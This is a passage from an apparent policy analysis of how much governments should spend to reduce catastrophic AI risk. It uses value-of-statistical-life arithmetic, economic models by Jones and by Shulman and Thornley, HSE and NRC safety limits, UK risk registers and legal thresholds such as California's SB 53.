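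Economists take this price from people's own choices. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation currently sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

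Take the 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that the median expert gave in the LEAP survey, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill 10% of Americans, or about 34 million people. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is

0.003 × 34 million × $14.2 million ≈ $1.45 trillion

A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 0.3% to 0.27%, is worth about $145 billion, or $426 for each American. If the probability is 0.003%, the expected loss falls to $14.5 billion and the same measure is worth $1.45 billion. People who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree by the same factor about how much to spend.

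The "tenth" is also uncertain. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out in a comment that evaluating a policy requires an estimate of what it would change. For an asteroid, astronomers can work out what would happen if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

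### Why the price is contested

At $14.2 million each, the deaths of 34 million people come to $483 trillion, more than fifteen years of American output. No country could pay that, but none has to, because the price is being applied to a small risk of death for each person. A 0.3% chance of an event that kills one person in ten gives each American a 0.03% chance of dying, or 3 in 10,000. That is about half the chance of dying on the road over five years, and close to the risks economists use to measure the value of a statistical life (VSL).

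The price becomes less reliable as the probability rises. If the probability of catastrophe were 20%, each American would have a 2% chance of dying, and removing that risk would be worth $284,000 per person. That is more than three years of output per head, and people cannot pay several times their income for safety.

Another objection is that the deaths would happen all at once. A society can absorb 34 million deaths spread over many years, but suddenly losing a tenth of its people might also cause its hospitals, food supply and government to collapse. The VSL leaves out that damage. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner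 (2025) in *The Economics of p(doom)*, is that a population can replace individuals who die but cannot recover if everyone dies. Both points suggest that $145 billion is too low.

Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency is abandoning its longstanding practice of calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. An agency that does this still has to decide how strict a limit should be, but it no longer shows how much weight it gives to people's health.

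### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates of the risk over the next century (10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics) into a total risk of 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They propose a ten-year package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

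Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that cut saves about 181,500 American lives on average. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley use a VSL of only $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, which values those lives at $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounted by 7% a year. The benefit is then worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points), the benefits are 20 times the cost.

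The estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture, but it isn't evidence. If the total risk were ten times lower and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion on their cautious assumptions, and about $160 billion with the higher VSL and lower discount rate. Counting only these benefits, the package would then fail the cost-benefit test.

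Most of the spending could be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. About $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion is for preventing pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost per year. That calculation is based on the observed frequency of pandemics, about one per century.

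AI safety has no such record, but it is a very small part of the package, at up to $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious assumptions, that money is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by about 1 in 65,000, which is a much easier threshold to meet than the one for the whole package.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their calculation. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. A government that acted on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley would instead count citizens' own concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government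 could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

### Jones's much larger figure

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches far higher sums, also without counting future generations. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, though he doubts 4% was the ideal amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

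His model then asks how much risk the money would remove. If society spends k years' worth of its output, the remaining chance of extinction is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^k]

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's output would remove. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with other values, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was zero in about a third of them because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

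The 15.8% does not follow from the assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years uses 1.58 years' output and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person, but it costs about $134,000. Even the first year's worth of output, $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000. The model seems to mix units, with spending measured in ten-year blocks of income and the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the best amount to spend is zero in the main case and would be zero in more than a third of the simulations.

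Jones's simpler argument still holds, but it depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% extinction risk. The same spending would not be worthwhile if the risk were the LEAP experts' estimate of a 0.3% chance of losing a tenth of the population. Removing that whole risk is worth $4,260 per American, slightly less than the cost of spending 1% of output for five years, which is about $4,300.

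### What slowing AI would cost

A measure that slows AI also delays its benefits, and these belong on the cost side. In Jones's 2023 model, society can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-off chance of killing everyone. If U₀ is total welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare with it when all goes well, the highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

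| γ | Highest acceptable extinction risk | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The risk worth taking falls so sharply because welfare has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, to match official figures. With γ = 2, welfare today is then 6 and the limit is 7, so even infinite wealth could raise welfare by only a sixth. The limit does not apply to gains from longer lives, which is why the last column is so much higher.

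Growiec and Prettner use a similar model but find that society should accept much less risk. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, the most risk society should accept is 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its table lists 0.0028 as a fraction.) With a γ of 2, the limit is about 0.001%. Much of the difference from Jones's results comes from how the two models value life. Theirs implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption when γ is 1.5, compared with six times in Jones's. Jones's value is much closer to what people pay for safety, so his limits are the better guide.

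Both models compare adopting AI with doing without it, but governments can also delay it. A forum post that extends Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause for safety research and allows for growth from sources other than AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

Even a short delay can do more harm than good when the risk is low. In the American example, cutting the 0.3% risk by a tenth is worth $145 billion, or just under half a per cent of one year's output, and would save 10,200 lives on average. About 3 million Americans die every year. If medical advances would prevent one in 300 of those deaths, delaying the advances by a year would lose about as many lives as the cut in risk would save. Many of those people would be old, so the delay would lose fewer years of life. Testing models before release might delay such advances by weeks, but a long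 general pause could delay them by years.

### When the possible loss has no limit

All these calculations put some limit on how bad the outcome can be. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that without such a limit, the expected loss can be infinite under certain conditions. This happens because people have to learn from limited data how a risk behaves, and their remaining uncertainty gives the possible losses a heavy tail, like the death tolls of past wars. The result, known as the dismal theorem, apparently implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid even a small risk.

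Suppose a catastrophe could cut consumption to a half, a quarter or an eighth of today's level, and so on without end, with each outcome half as likely as the one before. With γ = 2, the welfare losses are 1, 3, 7 and 15 units, roughly doubling each time. The probability halves while the loss doubles, so each further step adds about the same amount to the expected loss, which grows without limit. If each outcome were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected loss would be finite.

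Nordhaus (2009) agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. The tail must be heavy enough, and the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The VSL does not meet the second condition because it puts a finite price on every death. At $14.2 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are valued at $4.8 quadrillion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of $4.8 trillion. The theorem therefore does not oblige the department to spend without limit, though it does show that the result can depend mostly on the probabilities of the worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

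### Several catastrophes at once

The department also has to plan for pandemics and nuclear war, and it cannot always judge each danger separately. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in a 2015 paper in the *American Economic Review* that a government may be right not to prevent one catastrophe even when preventing it would pass a cost-benefit test if considered alone.

Suppose that society would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to remove either of two catastrophes, and that removing either one costs 18%. Each project passes on its own. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits of several projects add up while their costs multiply, because a society that has paid for one is poorer and feels the next sacrifice more. With γ = 2, the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

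(1 + sum of the benefits B) ÷ (product of the costs 1 + K)

where B is 1/(1 − 0.20) − 1, or 0.25, and 1 + K is 1/(1 − 0.18), or 1.22. Doing nothing scores 1, preventing one catastrophe scores 1.025, and preventing both scores 1.009. The government should prevent one and live with the other.

This effect is tiny for measures that cost a fraction of a per cent of output, as most AI safety proposals short of a long pause would. For those, overlap between measures matters more. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1% risk from engineered viruses and two measures that would each halve it. The first to be adopted removes half a percentage point, and the second only a quarter. Two AI safety measures that each pass the test alone may therefore fail it together if both would prevent the same accidents.

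### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by losses can also lead to absurd decisions. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an astronomical number of happy days. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however low he puts the probability, the mugger can promise enough happy days to make the expected gain worth more than the wallet. Critics of spending on AI risk often say that the case for it relies on the same trick, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness justifies belief in God.

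The comparison is fair to arguments that rely on a minute probability and a vast number of future lives, but it does not apply to the $145 billion, which counts only Americans alive today. By the same method, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance that every American dies would be worth less than $5,000 to the whole country. A 0.3% chance is three billion times as large, and well within the range of risks people insure against. Officials can also look for evidence that would raise or lower an estimate of 0.3%, whereas no realistic evidence could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

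The decision should depend on how much the measure changes the probability. Cutting a 0.3% risk by a tenth lowers it by about 1 in 3,300. If a grant to one laboratory lowers the risk by one in a billion, the grant is worth about $480,000. The department should judge it by that figure rather than by the size of the catastrophe.

### When pessimism weakens the case

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that for longtermists a higher risk can make prevention less valuable. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. That is only five centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20%, because extinction would probably come soon anyway, compared with a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%.

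Now suppose that a policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting a risk by a given fraction does not depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk, and neither is worth more than one century of human life. If a policy instead lowers the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, it is a hundred times more valuable when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

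Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 200 centuries of human life instead of a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to about 27 centuries. Thorstad calls the belief in a short dangerous period the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks it is probably false. Longtermists who think the risk from AI is very high therefore also need to argue that it will soon become very low.

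The department does not need one because it counts people alive now. Most of them will be dead within a century whatever happens later, so a high risk in the next five years makes prevention more valuable to them. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to leave far-future lives out of the calculation, as Shulman and Thornley propose, but it doesn't reduce the $145 billion.

### Acting when the probability is disputed

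Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who was then a federal judge, argued in a 2004 book on catastrophes that governments should weigh costs and benefits even when nobody can agree on a probability. He suggested working backwards from what they already spend to the probability that would justify it. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Dividing this by the $483 trillion loss in the American example gives a risk of about one in 10 million a year, assuming that $50 million a year was the right amount and would have removed the whole danger. The LEAP experts' average to 2030 is several thousand times higher. Low spending could still have been right if there was nothing useful to buy, but a government would have to argue for that.

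Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, supports precaution in a narrower set of cases. When a possible outcome is catastrophic and officials cannot assign it a probability, he thinks they may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called "maximin." He adds that the precaution must not cost too much or create comparable dangers.

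This condition matters because Sunstein is a leading critic of the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Restricting a technology can cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids both the technology and the restriction. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a takeover, but it might also leave the world without a vaccine that AI would have designed in time to stop a pandemic. If one country restricts its companies, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. If both options could end in 800 million deaths, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and officials have to ask which is more likely to end that way.

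Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic government to limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask for the evidence behind it. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures on paper, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is vital that the 1% estimate has a sound basis, and they do not believe it does. They want governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

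Another reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Suppose, as an invented example, that better security and incident reporting cost $5 billion, bring $6 billion of other benefits such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks, and cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2%. A strict limit on AI development would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk. The table shows the net benefit to the United States at three probabilities over a five-year plan. The highest is the 20% derived from Paul Christiano's estimate of takeover risk.

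| Probability of catastrophe | Security and reporting | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | +$1.3 billion | −$993 billion |
| 0.3% | +$30 billion | −$276 billion |
| 20% | +$1.9 trillion | +$47 trillion |

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule selects security and reporting in every row. That choice is right in the first two rows, where it avoids a very expensive mistake. In the last row, it leaves the country with a 19.6% chance of catastrophe instead of the 10% it could have had. The sums in that row stretch the VSL too far to be taken literally, but the ranking of the two policies is not in doubt. The rule is therefore useful for choosing the first measures, but it is a poor reason to rule out all others.

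The demand for public justification also applies to leaving AI unrestricted. Companies that build a system that might kill a tenth of the population impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. A government that allows this relies on the belief that the risk is low, and reasonable people also reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions take away freedom. That is a reasonable starting point when the harm is small or reversible, but harder to defend when the people harmed could not be compensated afterwards.

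A minister can meet part of their demand without defending any single forecast. If a measure costs C, removes a fraction f of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the measure breaks even at a probability of

p = C / (f × L)

For the strict limit, the break-even probability p is $1 trillion divided by half of $483 trillion, or about 0.41%. The LEAP figure of 0.35% for the five-year plan is just below this, and the AI models' 0.75% is well above it. Giving Christiano's view a weight of only 2% raises the LEAP figure above 0.41%. For security and reporting, the break-even probability is zero, because their other benefits already cover the cost. The public can then debate whether the risk exceeds 0.41% and whether the strict limit would halve it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make AI more dangerous, f is negative and no probability would justify the limit.

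## Comparing the risk with safety limits and government risk lists

Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify any danger. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors therefore set limits as well, and the department can compare its estimates of AI risk with these limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its limits partly on the idea that everyone has a right to some level of protection, whatever other people gain from the activity.

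### Limits for one person and for many deaths

An individual risk limit caps one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE sets it at 1 in 1,000 for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. Below 1 in a million, a risk is "broadly acceptable" and inspectors usually ask for no further precautions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

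A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between 50 accidents that each kill one person and one explosion that kills 50. Regulators who want to treat them differently use an FN curve, which plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve falls as N rises, so larger accidents have to be rarer. HSE sets one point on the curve by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

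That figure came from a political judgement. Parliament discussed the danger from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers decided that the risk remaining after improvements was just tolerable. Later estimates put around 50 of the UK's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites above that limit.

The operator has to justify a risk in the tolerable zone. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced this to explaining what more the operator could do and why it has not done it. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of regulations on major accidents.) High cost justifies not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit, which would mean that an operator close to the intolerable zone must spend up to £10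 for every £1 of benefit.

This rule would reverse one of the earlier results. The strict limit on AI development, at a cost of $1 trillion, broke even at a 0.41% probability of catastrophe. If benefits count ten times as much as costs, the limit breaks even at 0.041%, far below the 0.35% that the LEAP panel's forecasts imply for the five-year plan. But HSE's rule concerns an operator's spending on its own site. Much of the $1 trillion would be benefits that the public loses, possibly including medicines, and there is no good reason to count a death from a delayed medicine as a tenth of a death from AI.

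### Safety goals for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators took two decades to settle on numerical safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* starts its account in 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed linking the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

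After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a goal of no more than one large fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. It chose not to ask for a much lower rate because nobody could show with great confidence that a plant had achieved one, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once. The committee also asked for separate limits on what happened after a melt, so that safety would not depend on prevention alone.

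Under the NRC's final policy, adopted in 1986, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. Designers usually work with two simpler targets, which What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives as less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large early release of radiation in 100,000. The world has had three core-melt accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, which is slightly worse than the first target, though that record includes many reactors the NRC never regulated. The NRC says these are goals, not limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

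### Extending the limits to 800 million deaths

HSE treated its 50-death criterion as a point on a curve where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare:

F(N) = 1/5,000 × 50/N

For N = 800 million, F is 1 in 80 billion a year. The LEAP experts' forecast to 2030 works out to about 1 in 1,500 a year, 53 million times higher.

The criterion was not designed for a catastrophe of this size. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. An event that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50, and extrapolating that far makes the limit depend on the slope of the curve. In 1980 the NRC's advisers gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2. Using that exponent for the slope would make the limit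 28 times stricter, at 1 in 2.2 trillion.

The extended limit also cannot help in choosing between forecasts, because they all exceed it. Andrew Ng's estimate of extinction risk, about one in a billion a year, is 820 times the limit for 8.2 billion deaths. The historical rate for all causes, 0.1% to 0.2% a year, is about 100 million times the limit, so the world has never come close to meeting it.

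Applying the limits on individual risk to AI requires much less extrapolation. If an AI catastrophe would kill 10% of people, each person's annual risk of dying in one is a tenth of the catastrophe's annual probability.

| Forecast | Annual chance of the event | Compared with the extended FN limit | Each person's annual risk | HSE's zone for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng (extinction) | 1 in 1 billion | 820 times | 1 in 1 billion | Broadly acceptable |
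| XPT superforecasters, to 2100 | 1 in 3,600 | 22 million times | 1 in 36,000 | Tolerable if as low as practicable |
| LEAP experts, to 2030 | 1 in 1,500 | 53 million times | 1 in 15,000 | Tolerable if as low as practicable |
| AIRO models, to 2030 | 1 in 900 | 90 million times | 1 in 9,000 | Just unacceptable |
| Christiano, if half of takeovers kill 10% | 1 in 19 | 4 billion times | 1 in 190 | Unacceptable |

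The LEAP figure is close to the 1 in 14,564 risk that British mining and quarrying workers, including those on offshore rigs, faced in 1999–2000. Those workers chose their jobs and were paid for them. The LEAP figure is also a minimum, because "at least 10%" includes disasters that kill far more. If the average catastrophe killed over 15% of humanity, the LEAP experts' forecast would exceed the public limit too.

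The American goal is stricter. About 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, so the goal of 0.1% of that risk is 1 in 2 million, and the LEAP figure is more than 100 times higher. By either country's standard, the median expert's estimate is too high for a regulator to ignore, though it is low enough that HSE would not necessarily ban the activity.

AI can also be compared with HSE's original criterion, which was made for accidents that kill 50 people. LEAP forecasts a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1 in 25 a year, or 200 times HSE's limit. But HSE's limit applies to a single site, whereas the forecast covers every AI system in the world. If all 1,400 British hazard sites were exactly at the limit, Britain would have an accident that kills 50 people every three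 or four years. A regulator has to decide whether one installation means a model, a company or the whole industry before anyone can say whether AI breaks the limit.

### Limits made for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to define the level at which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Jackson and colleagues count sixteen signatories and trace the idea to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons outright.

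The companies' frameworks mostly define that level by what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used nearly the same scale. Both documents list dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Neither gives a maximum annual probability of harm.

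An AI model's capabilities are easier to test than the probability that it helps cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps someone start a catastrophic pandemic, and 100 people a year tried. To stay within that limit, the model could give each of them at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. No trial could check this directly, because even if 300 novices tried a harmless version of the task and all failed, the result would rule out only success rates above about 1%. A developer can test whether the model helps novices with the early steps, but has to rely on a risk model for the rest.

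In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended a compromise in which developers use probability limits to help set capability thresholds, but base release decisions mainly on capabilities. They also thought regulators, rather than companies, should eventually set the probability limits. Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT went further in 2025 and urged companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence. They called this probability the Compton constant, after a physicist who had considered the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

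A limit on capabilities is the more practical choice for now, for the same reason that the NRC's advisers did not demand a melt rate nobody could demonstrate. But the public cannot tell from a list of capabilities whether a company is accepting a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

### AI on the UK's risk lists

The British government compares dangers on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The 2026 edition of its National Risk Register has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials score impact from 1 to 5 across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. They give a future pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance within five years.

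Three features of the grid make it a poor tool for extreme risks:

- The top impact score has no upper end. In the 2023 method from the Cabinet Office, it began at just over 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed 10% of the British population, about 7 million people, would get the same score as one that killed 1,001.
- The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, from 1 in 600 to 1 in a trillion.
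- Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", from which officials have already removed highly unlikely variations. With a heavy-tailed danger, those variations may account for much of the expected harm.

With LEAP's 0.35% for the five-year plan, an AI catastrophe would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the grid, in the same row as a pandemic and a national power outage. But the UK government does not list it that way. Its register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance, because chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 of these risks by a different method.

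An MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already included AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate register of AI risks kept by the science and technology department. By October, the government was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

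The label "chronic" suits mass unemployment or a slow loss of human influence, but not an engineered pandemic or a sudden takeover, which would be emergencies. The Cabinet Office itself wrote in 2023 that AI spans both the chronic and acute categories. Officials now have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so they can count an AI-designed virus under pandemics or biological attacks. AI's contribution is then easy to miss, because adding 0.35 percentage points to a risk already scored at 5–25% would rarely change the score.

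The government can fairly answer that the register is meant for emergency planners. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) calls it a planning tool, not a prediction. Stockpiles and response teams are useful whatever causes the emergency, and a hospital needs the same generator whether a storm or an AI agent cuts the power. But these preparations would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and none of them is large enough to deal with 7 million deaths.

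### How a short assessment period hides a rising risk

In another written answer, *Climate Change*, Jarvis (2025) explained that the register covers acute events likely to occur within two to five years. This period is sensible for floods, whose probability changes slowly, but it can mislead when a hazard is growing.

Take an invented hazard of 0.01% in 2027 that doubles every three years. The chance of a catastrophe in each successive five-year plan is then:

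| Plan | Chance of a catastrophe | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 0.08% | 1 |
| 2032–2036 | 0.27% | 2 |
| 2037–2041 | 0.84% | 2 |
| 2042–2046 | 2.6% | 3 |
| 2047–2051 | 8.2% | 4 |
| 2052–2056 | 24% | 4 |

The first plan gives the danger the lowest possible score, although the chance over all thirty years is 33%. If officials classed it as malicious and looked only two years ahead, they would find a risk of 0.02%. Each plan would be accurate, but the register would give no warning until the risk was already growing fast. Jarvis added that officials consider longer-term trends when they review the register, but a trend that has not yet changed a score is easy to overlook.

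The United States has assessed risks over a longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to forecast whether they would rise or fall significantly in the next ten. The research organisation RAND published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing in the coming decade. It found that AI could amplify the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure or leave people without power over their future.

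In the invented example, a 30-year assessment would have identified the danger but, like a figure for the whole century, would not have shown when it became serious. The requirement to forecast the trend helps fill that gap, and British officials could adopt it with little effort by printing next to each score in their register the score they expect in the following plan. The American law's main weakness for AI is that it requires a new report only every ten years. RAND finished its assessment two years before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

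### How low the legal thresholds are

Lawmakers use "catastrophic" for much smaller events than RAND did. California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

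New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no number of deaths. The term covers the risk that the most capable models could significantly affect the EU's market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The code of practice that helps developers comply names four such risks, which Chin lists as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

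| Where the threshold appears | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50, or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more, or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands, or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | More than 800 million | None |

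Low thresholds make sense in a law because a developer can investigate and report an incident that injures 60 people, and a regulator can learn from it before something worse happens. If a law applied only after 800 million deaths, the government might no longer be able to enforce it.

LEAP's experts think an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is much more likely than a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and they expect it much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave the smaller event, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and even odds of coming by 2035. Combined with their 62% chance that it happens by 2050, that is roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Their forecasts imply a 0.35% chance of the larger catastrophe in the 2027–2031 plan, and three-fifths of the risk they see of it this century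 falls after 2050.

The legal definitions do not match LEAP's question exactly. SB 53's damage threshold is a hundred times lower, which makes the event even more likely, but the three routes exclude some of the accidents the forecasters had in mind. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and an ordinary error in a power grid's software would probably not count under the California law. Even so, the choice of threshold alone would move AI's likelihood score from 2 to 4 on the British risk grid.

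## Deciding whether to act now or wait

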